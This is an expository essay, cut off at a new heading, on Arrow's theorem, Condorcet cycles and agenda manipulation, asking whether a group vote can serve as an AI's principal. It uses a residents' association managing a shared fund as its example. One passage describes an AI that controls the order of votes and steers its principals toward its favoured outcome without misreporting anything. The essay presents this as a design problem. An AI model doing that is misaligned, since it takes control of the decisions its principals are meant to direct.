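# Arrow's theorem and Condorcet cycles as objections to making a vote an AI's principal

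## Letting a vote stand in for the person an AI serves

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' differing preferences into one decision, has two well-known and discouraging results. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet observed that majority preferences can form a cycle, now called a Condorcet cycle: a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. With three or more options, any method of combining individual rankings that meets a few modest-looking conditions will either fail to produce a consistent group ranking for some combinations of preferences or let one person dictate the result.

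An AI could serve many people by letting them vote and serving the outcome as it would serve a single person. Writers on artificial intelligence have used both results to object that the outcome can be cyclic, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the AI may have no coherent preference to serve.

### One principal, one set of preferences

An AI's *principal* is the person or body whose wishes or instructions it should serve. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent, and Korinek and Balwit (2022) keep that meaning in *Aligned with Whom*. A principal can be an organization, such as a firm that hires an accountant. AI companies use the term similarly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, uses it only for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf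 it should act. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. If Claude negotiates for a user, the other party is not a principal. Claude should still care about that party's interests, but it does not take that party's orders.

Most alignment research starts from one principal with one set of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises this assumption and traces it to rational choice theory, which models a person as someone who ranks outcomes and picks the best one available. If the ranking meets certain axioms, a utility function can represent it by giving each outcome a number, and the person acts as if maximising that number. This suits machine learning very well because its methods maximise a number.

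The assumption remains even when the data come from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known kind of preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers use the comparisons to train a reward model that gives each answer one score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes the people interchangeable. When two of them disagree, the engineers in effect treat the disagreement as noise around a shared judgment.

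On many tasks people largely agree, and letting a vote stand in for the person an AI serves then does little harm. But suppose the three members of a residents' association own a building together and let an AI manage their shared fund. This year the fund can cover only one thing. The AI can repair the roof (A), install solar panels (B) or keep the money in reserve (C). The members disagree because they want different things, not because one of them is mistaken about a preference they all share.

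### Putting the vote in the principal's place

One response is to keep the methods built for a single principal and put a group in the principal's place. The members vote, and the AI treats the result as it would treat one person's wishes. A group and its decision procedure, taken as one principal, form a *composite principal*.

Korinek and Balwit come close to this proposal. They separate direct alignment, where an AI pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, where it pursues the goals of society at large. They then imagine an ideal case in which society has complete and well-defined preferences over everything the AI might have to choose between, and itself creates, runs and controls the AI. Social alignment then reduces to direct alignment, since society "would essentially act as the operator". They offer this as a benchmark and consider it out of reach in practice.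 Because the AI belongs to the residents' association, control is easier to secure than well-defined preferences, which a vote may not be able to supply.

The same people, with the same opinions, can form different composite principals depending on the voting rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count, which awards points for each position on a ballot, puts C first. Instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first places and counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which compares options head to head and discards the narrowest majority when the majorities conflict, puts B first.

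Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure before the AI can serve it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must settle who has a say, how to find out what those people think, and how to combine the answers. Baum also argues that they cannot leave these questions to the AI, because any process it used to answer them would already have some answer built in. The association, for instance, would have to decide whether tenants vote as well as owners, and it could not fairly put that question to the owners alone, because leaving tenants out of that vote would already take a side.

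An AI could instead weigh the members' interests itself. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this alternative. It extends the assistance game, a model in which a robot acts for one human and is at first unsure what that human wants, to a robot that acts for several people. The people make choices that reveal what they like, and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Such a robot has several principals and makes the group decision itself. If the association owned one, it might install solar panels against the mild opposition of two members because the third cared much more. An AI whose principal is the vote would not do that on its own initiative. It could point out how much the panels mattered to the third member and suggest voting again, but if the members voted for the roof, it would repair the roof.

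Virtual democracy, one of the approaches that *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) describes, is a borderline case. A computer learns a model of each person's preferences and uses the models to vote on people's behalf. Because a fixed voting rule still decides the outcome, the arrangement is closer to a composite principal than to a robot that adds up payoffs.

### What the AI has to get from the vote

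How much an AI needs from a vote depends on its task. To spend this year's money, it needs only a single choice, as long as that choice is feasible. If the members choose the roof but no roofer is free until spring, the AI can move on to the second choice only if the vote produced a ranking.

An AI needs more than a ranking of outcomes to plan under uncertainty. Suppose it can hire a cheap roofer who does a good job four times in five and otherwise wastes the money. If a sound roof has a utility of 1 and a botched one has a utility of 0, hiring the roofer has an expected utility of 0.8. Keeping the money in reserve could have a utility of 0.7 or 0.9, and either value ranks it between the sound roof and the botched one. The AI should hire the roofer if the value is 0.7 but keep the money if it is 0.9. Because the ranking is the same in both cases, the AI needs a utility function that measures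 how much better one outcome is than another.

Members may also prefer not to vote on every bill. They could vote once on a standing rule, such as a minimum balance for the reserve, and leave the AI to apply it hundreds of times. *The End Justifies the Mean* is about collective choices of this sort. Conitzer and colleagues discuss a broader version, a constitution, which is a list of written principles that developers train a model to follow. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, include a yes-or-no vote on whether anyone should build a given system at all. A Condorcet cycle needs at least three options, so it can't arise in that yes-or-no vote, but it can in the others.

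### The objection

An *ordering* ranks all the options from better to worse, allowing ties but not cycles, so a member who puts the roof above the panels and the panels above the reserve must also put the roof above the reserve. Three options permit 13 orderings, six of them without ties. A *profile* is the list of every member's ordering, so three members and three options give 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible profiles. A *voting rule* turns a profile into a group choice, a group ranking or a lottery over the options. The association has to adopt its rule without knowing which profile will occur, this year or in any later year.

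Arrow's question, in the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), was which procedures lead from people's preferences to a collective ordering of the alternatives. The objection takes his answer and applies it to the composite principal:

1. An AI can serve a principal only if the principal has a consistent ordering of the options.
2. No acceptable voting rule guarantees a consistent ordering.
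3. The failures arise in cases an AI will meet.
4. So a vote cannot be an AI's principal.

A cycle shows the case for premise 1 most clearly. If majorities of the association preferred the roof to the panels, the panels to the reserve, and the reserve to the roof, then whichever the AI spent the money on, a majority would have preferred something else. It is not obvious what serving such a principal would mean. Still, premise 1 is a claim about agency, and no theorem about voting can establish it.

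Premise 2 rests on Arrow's theorem. The word "acceptable" in that premise stands for Arrow's conditions, so anyone who finds one of them unreasonable can reject the premise while accepting the proof. The argument also needs premise 3, because the theorem shows only that some profile causes trouble. If no real group ever had such a profile, the AI could serve the vote for decades without a problem. How often these profiles occur is a question of fact. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion goes slightly further than they do, since they most directly support the claim that a vote will *sometimes* fail as a principal.

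Two other objections to voting are easy to confuse with this one. Members might vote dishonestly to steer the result, a problem Fickinger and colleagues discuss for their robot. A majority might also vote for something terrible. The forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a case in which 51 per cent of humanity agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to see the other 49 per cent hurt. A powerful AI bound to choose whatever wins every head-to-head vote would hurt them as much as it could. This is a serious objection to majority rule, but it concerns the content of the group's ordering, which is perfectly consistent.

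### Who has raised it, and who reads the same results differently

The objection entered AI writing through Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent machine should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Baum found one brief academic discussion of social choice in this connection, by Tarleton in 2010. The following year Luke Muehlhauser, posting on the forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2011), asked in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* what the machine should do if people's preferences still differed after extrapolation. Muehlhauser presented Arrow's theorem as the obstacle to merging those preferences, and thought that measuring their strength would avoid it.

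An anonymous post on the same forum, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), disputed that escape and proposed the theorem as potentially "one of the strongest objections" to Yudkowsky's idea. It also supported premise 1 by noting that an agent with circular preferences is open to a Dutch book, a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The most popular reply to the post warned against taking theorems too seriously in real-world decisions, because they often no longer hold when their assumptions are slightly relaxed.

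Writers first made this argument about imagined superintelligences and later applied it to language models. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to preference training and concluded that universal alignment by democratic means is impossible. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) also cites Arrow in arguing that human preferences do not combine into any stable collective interest, though it grants that human welfare has risen over time without one.

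Conitzer and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. In a paper that came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, they ask whether a system will behave inconsistently if its feedback comes from people who disagree. They answer that careless aggregation can produce cycles, but that the theory used to discover this also provides the means of preventing it. They take the general lesson of the research since Arrow to be that a group that wants to rank options without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes has to relax *independence*. This condition requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how members rank those two. A group that gives it up has many voting rules to choose from.

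Conitzer and colleagues add that developers already aggregate preferences. Fitting one reward model to comparisons from people who disagree amounts to applying a voting rule that nobody chose deliberately. They want developers to choose the rule openly. In one version of their plan, a jury ranks several answers to the same prompt, an explicit rule combines the rankings, and the developers train the reward model on the result. In a more radical version without that training, the system generates candidate answers to each incoming question, simulates how a representative group of people would rate them, and returns the winner. This comes very close to giving the AI a composite principal that votes anew on every question.

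This is a reply to premise 2 of the numbered argument. On this view, a rule can be acceptable without satisfying independence, but the choice among the remaining rules is still open. The reply's own example of 23 voters shows how much can depend on that choice.

Other work from 2026 also uses the theory to guide design. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, when people's utilities are linear, aligning an AI with them is itself a social choice problem. Bachmann and colleagues model a deployed AI as a voting rule: it takes a request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake, and returns an outcome. No such system will satisfy a condition like unanimity perfectly, so they suggest scoring systems by how often they break it. Many current systems accept no such preferences from the public, which Bachmann and colleagues think may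 be more extreme than dictatorship.

Korinek and Balwit accept the impossibility results and don't require a group to rank every option. If members agree that A is better than B and better than C, but cannot agree on how to rank B against C, the group has a *partial* ordering, and an AI is socially aligned as long as it never contradicts that ordering. If all three residents put the roof first, the AI should repair it, whatever they think about panels and savings. Korinek and Balwit leave the choices that the ordering doesn't settle to governance, the laws and institutions by which societies resolve disputes. They expect the ordering to settle fewer choices as groups grow. A nation will agree about much less than three neighbours, who may agree about most of what their building needs.

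## Majority cycles and the order of votes

Suppose the three members of the residents' association rank their options like this:

- Member 1: roof, panels, reserve (ABC)
- Member 2: panels, reserve, roof (BCA)
- Member 3: reserve, roof, panels (CAB)

Each member has an ordinary reason for their ranking. Member 1 lives on the top floor, where the roof leaks into the hallway. Member 2 wants lower electricity bills and thinks the roof will last a few more winters. Member 3 would rather not spend anything, but if the money must be spent, would rather spend it on repairs.

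The AI now asks them to vote on each pair of options. Members 1 and 3 prefer the roof to the panels, so the roof wins 2–1. Members 1 and 2 prefer the panels to the reserve, so the panels win 2–1. Members 2 and 3 prefer the reserve to the roof, so the reserve wins 2–1, even though the roof beat the panels and the panels beat the reserve. This is a Condorcet cycle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces with the same three rankings.

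Each member is consistent, since each of the three rankings is an ordering, but the majority relation, the list of which option beats which, forms a cycle because a different pair of members makes up the majority each time. Three head-to-head votes without ties can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) sets out all eight. Six match an ordering of the three options, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A majority can produce any of the eight, including the two cycles that no individual's ordering can produce.

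Each option is ranked first once, second once and third once, so a rule that treats all members alike and all options alike can only produce a three-way tie.

### How the order picks the winner

Groups often don't vote on every pair. They put two options to a vote, put the winner up against the next option, and stop when the list runs out. The association can do this in three ways:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
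|---|---|---|---|
| Roof against panels | Roof | Roof against reserve | Reserve |
| Panels against reserve | Panels | Panels against roof | Roof |
| Reserve against roof | Reserve | Reserve against panels | Panels |

The option introduced last wins each time. Each option loses to exactly one other, and the first vote eliminates the one that would beat the last option. The panels would beat the reserve, for example, so someone who wants the reserve can introduce it after the panels have lost to the roof. Nobody has to lie or miscount, and every vote is decided by a 2–1 majority.

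With four options, the order of votes can select one that every member ranks below another. This is worse than letting the order settle a three-way tie, which is arguably little worse than drawing straws. Let option D be the same reserve fund, held in an account that charges a fee. Everyone ranks it just below the free account, so the rankings become ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. The AI first puts the panels against the free reserve, and the panels win 2–1. The panels then lose 2–1 to the roof. Finally, the roof loses 2–1 to the fee-charging account, because Members 2 and 3 would both rather save than repair. The association now pays a fee, although all three members preferred the free account.

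Four options allow twelve agendas of this kind. Five of them select the panels, three the roof, three the free reserve, and only this one the fee-charging account. A random order would therefore probably have spared the association the fee, but somebody who knew the rankings could have chosen the order that led to it.

An individual who chooses in stages has no such problem. In 1973 the economist Charles Plott defined a test for this difference, called *path independence*. A procedure is path independent if choosing from separate groups of options and then choosing among the winners always gives the same result as choosing from the whole list at once, however the options are grouped. In symbols, *f*(S ∪ T) = *f*(*f*(S) ∪ *f*(T)) for all sets of options S and T, where *f*(S) is what the procedure chooses from S.

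Member 1 passes the test, since the roof wins whichever group it is in and then wins the final. Majority voting fails the test because of the cycle. If the association votes between the roof and the panels first, it ends up with the reserve, but if it votes between the panels and the reserve first, it ends up with the roof. Its choice from the full list can't match both results.

Dividing the options once can give an organiser complete control over the result. In *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections*, De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro (2026) arrange the candidates in a circle. Each voter has a randomly drawn favourite and ranks the others clockwise from there, as in the association's three rankings but on a larger scale. An organiser who has not seen the ballots splits the candidates into two equal groups, and the candidate with the most votes in each group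 goes on to a run-off. To elect a particular candidate, the organiser puts roughly the fifth of the field that comes just before the target on the circle in the other group. In the vote on the target's group, everyone whose favourite is in that fifth votes for the target. The organiser divides the other candidates so as to scatter the remaining votes and produce a run-off opponent whom about four in five voters rank below the target.

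With 51 voters and 30 candidates, there is a more than 91 per cent chance that the same ballots could have elected any of the 30, given the right split. De Santis and colleagues built this as a worst case to find out how much power a split can confer, not as a model of a real electorate. Still, the winner would get about 80 per cent of the run-off vote, and nobody looking at that figure would suspect the split.

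### When the AI writes the questions

An AI that manages a fund for busy people may never hold a meeting. It could message the members whenever a decision comes up, asking, for example, whether to keep the money in reserve instead of repairing the roof as currently planned. They answer yes or no, and each answer leads to the next question. The AI may well decide which question comes first. People have already suggested a similar role for AI in larger groups. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, cites a list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, including helping to set the agenda.

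The AI doesn't need a favourite for this to matter. It might ask about the cheapest options first, or take them in the order in which the members happened to mention them. If the members have the cyclic rankings, they get whichever option that habit leaves until last. The AI then carries out the result as its principal's instruction, although the same members with the same opinions could just as easily have instructed it to do either of the other two things. An AI that did have a favourite could get its way without misreporting a vote or disobeying an order. This is awkward for the whole arrangement, because a principal is supposed to direct the agent, and here the agent would be choosing which directions to receive. (Leaving an option off the list is a separate power.)

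An AI is also unusually well placed to avoid the problem. Gersbach (2025) observes in *Propose or Vote* that evaluating every option becomes impractical when there are many of them, which is a large part of why groups vote in rounds. But if the members submit full rankings, a computer can compare every pair at once, which takes three comparisons for three options and 45 for ten. The AI could then detect any cycle and tell the members. They would still have to decide what to do about it, but they wouldn't mistake a result that depended on the order of votes for the will of the majority.

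### The flying club

The best-known evidence that agendas can steer real groups comes from *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978). Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club, and they used the agenda to steer its vote on how many aircraft to have and of what kinds. By their account, earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the planes and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

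A meeting can't vote on a few hundred fleets one by one, so the process Plott and Levine studied had people vote between sets of options. A vote on the number of planes, for example, sets all the fleets of one size against all the fleets of another. It isn't obvious how anybody should vote on a question like that. One member might choose the set containing their favourite fleet, while another avoids the set containing the fleet they least want. Plott and Levine modelled this uncertainty by treating each person as drawing at random from several such decision rules. A planner could then estimate an agenda's probable outcome without knowing how any particular member would reason.

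One meeting proves little, because the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Plott and Levine therefore ran several series of laboratory experiments, and concluded from them that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* proposes that "within a range of circumstances" one can control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but adds that nobody yet knows the limits of that range. Levine and Plott (1977) had already written about the subject for lawyers in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*.

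The flying club resembles an AI's situation more closely than the three-member cycle does, since an AI with a few hundred possible budgets would also have to group them somehow. This kind of influence doesn't require a cycle, because a vote between sets can eliminate an option that would have beaten every other option in a pairwise vote.

In later experiments, reported in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob let a designer organise a group but not make its decisions. The designer chose who sat on each subcommittee, who chaired it, which alternatives it could consider and what voting rule it used. Even with limited information about what the participants wanted, the designer could move the group's decisions towards the designer's own preferences, and the participants thought the process was fair.

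That finding matters for anyone who judges an AI-run vote by how people feel about it afterwards. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 181 online workers, some of whom an AI interviewed about workplace policies. The paper puts great weight on what political scientists call losers' consent, which is whether people who don't get their preferred outcome still accept it as legitimate. Such consent is worth having, but Plott and Merlob's participants accepted a process that somebody was steering, so consent is weak evidence that a vote wasn't steered.

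### What limits the setter's power

Suppose the leak gets worse and Member 2 moves the roof up one place, above the reserve. The rankings are now ABC, BAC and CAB. The roof beats the panels with the votes of Members 1 and 3, and it beats the reserve with the votes of Members 1 and 2. This makes it a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other head to head. The roof now wins under all three agendas in the table, because no option can defeat it once it enters the voting. Whoever chooses the order can therefore no longer change the result.

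This protection depends on how the AI words its questions. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) compares two common procedures. The *amendment procedure*, the one used so far, compares options in pairs and always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. In the *successive procedure*, voters consider one option at a time and decide whether to adopt it or move on to the rest. This procedure can miss the Condorcet winner.

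An AI that sends out yes-or-no questions could easily end up using the successive procedure. Suppose it first asks whether to repair the roof. Member 1 says yes, but members 2 and 3 say no because each hopes to get a favourite that comes later in the list. That leaves the panels and the reserve, and the panels win 2–1, even though two of the three members prefer the roof to the panels. If the AI had asked about the roof last, the roof would have won, as a Condorcet winner in last place always does. It is therefore safer for the AI to ask members to choose between the roof and the panels than to ask for a yes or no on the roof alone.

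Member 3 could have prevented this by thinking ahead and accepting the roof, because rejecting it leads to the panels, which Member 3 likes least. Voters who look ahead are the second limit on the setter. In the original three-way cycle, they change the result but don't remove the setter's power. Take the agenda in which the roof meets the panels and the winner meets the reserve. Member 1 can see that the roof would lose to the reserve, while the panels would beat it. So Member 1 votes for the panels despite preferring the roof, and the association buys panels. A setter who expects this can still get any of the three outcomes by picking a different agenda: leaving the reserve until last produces the panels, leaving the roof until last produces the reserve, and leaving the panels until last produces the roof.

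The setter does need to know whether voters will look ahead to later votes. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) gave committees a fixed series of two-way votes. People at first voted for whichever option they preferred at each step, but they became more strategic with experience. Meeting again with the same preferences increased strategic voting more than publicly announcing how many voters had each set of preferences. Residents who vote together on the same sort of bill every month might learn to look ahead, but people whom an AI consults once, on an unfamiliar question, probably won't.

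Looking ahead does help with the four-option agenda that ended in a needless fee. The members can see that if they choose the roof in the second vote, the fee-charging account will win the last one, so a majority sticks with the panels, which win. Shepsle and Weingast proved a more general result in 1984. Option A *covers* option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B. If the setter must fix the agenda in advance and the voters look ahead, the setter can't get them to choose any option that the starting option covers. The free reserve covers the fee-charging account, so an agenda that starts from the free reserve can't end with the fee.

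Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, show how much the outcome depends on whether the agenda is fixed in advance. Their worked example uses the same four-option profile with different letters. The money starts in the free reserve. In each of three rounds, the setter may propose one replacement for the current option, and the members accept or reject it by majority vote. The setter likes the fee-charging account best, then the roof, then the panels, then the free reserve, and chooses each proposal only when its round arrives.

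The setter proposes the panels first. If the members refuse, the setter still has two rounds left, enough to move them from the reserve to the panels and then to the roof. If they accept, the same two rounds will take them from the panels to the roof and then to the fee-charging account. So the first vote is in effect a choice between the roof and the fee-charging account, and Members 2 and 3 prefer the account. The proposal passes, and the next two pass for similar reasons. The members end up with the fee-charging account, even though all three foresaw this and none of them wants to pay the fee. A binding promise to refuse every proposal would have left all three better off, but the model doesn't allow such promises.

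By the general theorem, given enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite from any starting point if and only if the problem is *manipulable*, meaning that for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. A Condorcet winner that isn't the setter's favourite rules this out, because no majority prefers anything to it. Problems about dividing money are manipulable, and under simple majority rule three rounds are enough. The setter can make other problems manipulable by adding side payments, and in equilibrium never has to pay them. This should worry anyone who lets an AI propose how to split a shared fund and revise its proposals as the votes come in. Having the AI publish the whole series of votes beforehand would be safer, though perhaps not entirely safe. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) found that, even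 with strategic voters, agendas influence results more when the setter may use all the forms that parliamentary practice allows, not just the amendment procedure.

Open amendment is a third limit on the setter's power. If any member can call a further vote, somebody will propose replacing the fee-charging account with the free reserve, and the free reserve will win unanimously. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which endless chances to reconsider severely restrict the setter, and they remark that a setter therefore gains by inventing excuses for a deadline. But in the three-way cycle, open amendment never reaches a final choice, because whatever the association has just chosen, two members can gain by calling another vote. The roofer eventually needs an answer, so someone has to decide when the voting closes, and that person has much the same power as whoever used to decide the order.

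A group can also share the right to make proposals among its members. Under Gersbach's procedure, each member chooses either to propose or to vote, and proposers give up their vote. If two or more people propose, the group draws two of the proposals at random and the remaining members choose between them. A lone proposal takes effect automatically. Suppose the association is deciding only how much to keep in reserve, and the members want 2,000, 5,000 and 9,000 euros. The member in the middle can propose 5,000, which is the Condorcet winner. Neither of the others gains by making a rival proposal, since the one still voting would pick 5,000 over the opposite extreme. The procedure can go wrong when the number of members is even. In Gersbach's example with four people, the two most extreme members propose and a coin toss decides between them. Gersbach suggests adding an "AI voter", a machine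 that casts an extra vote to make the number odd. All of this assumes that the options lie along a single scale, and it is not obvious that roofs, panels and savings do.

*No Way Out* (2025) studies committees that vote through a series of two-way choices, and argues that the conditions that protect them from agenda manipulation also expose them to capture by special interests. An association that had secured its votes against manipulation by its own AI might still have to guard against capture by a special interest, such as a roofing contractor.

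## What Arrow's theorem proves

The association could replace majority voting with a rule that awards points, gives larger flats more votes or requires a two-thirds majority. Condorcet and Borda studied rules like these one at a time. Arrow instead listed properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have all of them.

### The five conditions

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn a profile into a group ranking. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

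1. *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible profile. The association's rule has to handle all 2,197, including those in which nobody wants to repair the roof.
2. *Social ordering*: the result is always an ordering. The association may rank the roof level with the panels, but it may not go round in a circle.
3. *Unanimity*: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group. If all three prefer the free account to the one with a fee, the association must rank it higher.
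4. *Independence*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
5. *Non-dictatorship*: there is no member whose strict preferences the group shares in every profile. Member 1 would be a dictator if the association always ranked one option above another whenever Member 1 did, even over the objections of both neighbours.

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to picture. In the cyclic profile (ABC, BCA, CAB), Member 1 prefers the roof to the reserve, and Members 2 and 3 prefer the reserve to the roof. Suppose all three change their minds only about the panels, so that the rankings become BAC, CAB and BCA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair of profiles to explain the condition. Each member still ranks the roof and the reserve as before, so independence requires the association's ranking of those two to stay the same. The Borda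 count violates this condition. With two points for a first place and one for a second, every option in the cyclic profile gets three points, so the roof and the reserve tie. After the change, the reserve still has three points but the roof has only two, so the reserve ranks above the roof.

Rules that meet four of the five conditions are easy to find. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering, and the Borda count fails only independence. A rule that copies Member 1's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. A rule that always ranks the roof first, the panels second and the reserve third, whatever the members prefer, fails only unanimity. If the association could rule out enough profiles in advance to prevent cycles, majority voting would meet every condition except unrestricted domain.

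Arrow called the conditions value judgments and didn't claim that they were self-evident. *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2013) stresses that they don't include equal treatment of the voters. The theorem would therefore still apply to the association if it gave the owner of the largest flat two votes.

### The proof

In the standard proof, a set of members, or bloc, is *decisive* for the roof over the panels if the association ranks the roof above the panels whenever everyone in the bloc does, whatever the other members prefer. By unanimity, the full membership is decisive for every pair of options. The proof shows that any decisive bloc of two or more members contains a smaller decisive bloc, so repeating the step leaves a single member who is decisive for every pair.

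It is easier to start with a property weaker than decisiveness. A bloc is *almost decisive* for the roof over the panels if it gets its way when everyone outside it prefers the panels to the roof. This is weaker because a perverse rule might let a bloc win against total opposition but lose once an outsider joined it. Arrow introduced decisive blocs and Amartya Sen added almost decisive ones, according to *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023).

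Now take any rule that meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity and independence.

**Power over one pair spreads to every pair.** Suppose a bloc is almost decisive for the roof over the panels. Take any profile in which everyone in the bloc prefers the roof to the reserve. Now change only the position of the panels. Members of the bloc put them between the roof and the reserve, and everyone else puts them first. In this new profile:

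- The association ranks the roof above the panels, because the bloc does and everyone else disagrees.
- It ranks the panels above the reserve, because every member does.
- So it ranks the roof above the reserve, because its ranking is an ordering.

Since nobody has changed how they rank the roof against the reserve, independence implies that the association must have ranked the roof above the reserve in the original profile too. The outsiders could have ranked those two in any way, so the bloc is fully decisive for the roof over the reserve.

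Moving the roof instead shows that the bloc is decisive for the reserve over the panels. Suppose that, in any profile where everyone in the bloc prefers the reserve to the panels, they move the roof between the two and everyone else moves it to last place. The association ranks the reserve above the roof by unanimity and the roof above the panels because the bloc is almost decisive for that pair, so it ranks the reserve above the panels. Repeating these moves from each new pair makes the bloc decisive for all six ordered pairs. With more than three options, the same moves reach every other pair.

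**A decisive bloc contains a smaller decisive bloc.** Suppose Members 1 and 2 are decisive together. Because the domain is unrestricted, the rule has to produce an ordering from the cyclic profile ABC, BCA and CAB. Members 1 and 2 both prefer the panels to the reserve, so the association does too, and only the roof's position remains to be settled.

If the association ranks the roof above the reserve, it sides with Member 1 against both others. By independence, it would do so in every profile where the members split this way. Member 1 is therefore almost decisive for the roof over the reserve, and so decisive for every pair.

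If the reserve is instead level with the roof or above it, the panels are also above the roof, because they are above the reserve. Only Member 2 ranked the panels above the roof, so Member 2 is decisive for every pair.

Either way the association has a dictator. In a larger group, suppose one part of the decisive bloc has Member 1's ranking, the rest of the bloc has Member 2's, and everyone outside has Member 3's. The same reasoning shows that one of the two parts is decisive. If we start with everybody and keep splitting the decisive part, we eventually reach a single person. The theorem needs a finite number of voters because with infinitely many the splitting might never end. Cato notes that most published proofs take these two steps, in a paper that proves the theorem differently.

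The proof in Grossi (2021), *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, shows that under Arrow's other conditions, the overlap of any two decisive blocs must itself be decisive. Majority rule violates this requirement. Members 1 and 3 form a majority, and so do Members 1 and 2, but the two majorities share only Member 1. In the cyclic profile, Members 1 and 3 put the roof above the panels, and Members 1 and 2 put the panels above the reserve. To be consistent, the association would have to put the roof above the reserve, which only Member 1 wants. Under majority voting, Members 2 and 3 overrule Member 1 and put the reserve above the roof, which creates a cycle.

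### Why two options are safe

Both steps of the proof require at least three options. With only two, a ranking can't contain a cycle, and every voting rule satisfies independence because there is no other option to ignore. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions.

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets a few reasonable conditions. In Grossi's version, which assumes an odd number of voters, none of them indifferent, the rule must always pick one winner, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and never make a winning option lose because it gained support.

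Suppose the association had a rule that picked the panels even though the roof led 2–1. Because the rule treats the options alike, it would pick the roof when the panels led 2–1. Because it treats the members alike, it wouldn't matter which of them was the roof's lone supporter. If a second member then switched to the roof, the extra support couldn't make the roof lose, so it would win with a 2–1 lead, which contradicts the starting assumption. If the number of voters is even, the rule has to allow ties, and May's theorem needs the slightly stronger condition that a single extra supporter turns a tie into a win.

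Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't apply when an AI asks its members an isolated yes-or-no question, but it still applies if the AI breaks a three-way choice into such questions.

### A cycle through every option

Most proofs of Arrow's theorem assume that the group's ranking is an ordering and show that there must be a dictator. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) instead assume unrestricted domain, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship. Building on D'Antoni's proof for voters who are never indifferent, they show that some profile then produces a cycle through every option.

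The main construction is short if the rule treats every pair of options alike and produces no ties when nobody is indifferent. It starts with a bloc of at least two members that can win a pairwise vote against everyone else, but would lose if any member left. If the bloc is split into two parts, neither part can win alone. The whole bloc can therefore put the roof above the panels, the outsiders and one part can put the panels above the reserve, and the outsiders and the other part can put the reserve above the roof, which completes a cycle. Under majority voting in the association, Members 1 and 3 form such a bloc, and the construction produces the profile ABC, BCA, CAB. With more options, Livson and Prokopenko repeat the same three patterns of support across the extra pairs. They deal with other kinds of rule separately.

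All four options form a cycle of this kind in the profile that cost the association a needless fee. The roof beats the panels, the panels beat the free account, the free account beats the fee-charging one, and the fee-charging one beats the roof. This is worse than a cycle among only three of the options, because the fourth might still beat the other three and give the AI an obvious choice.

Livson and Prokopenko conclude that a full cycle rules out any first-ranked option. That is true if every step is a strict preference. But their definition also counts a chain as a cycle if only one step is strict and the rest are ties, and then some option may remain unbeaten. A group might be content with an unbeaten option even if its ranking isn't fully consistent.

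### Settling for less consistency

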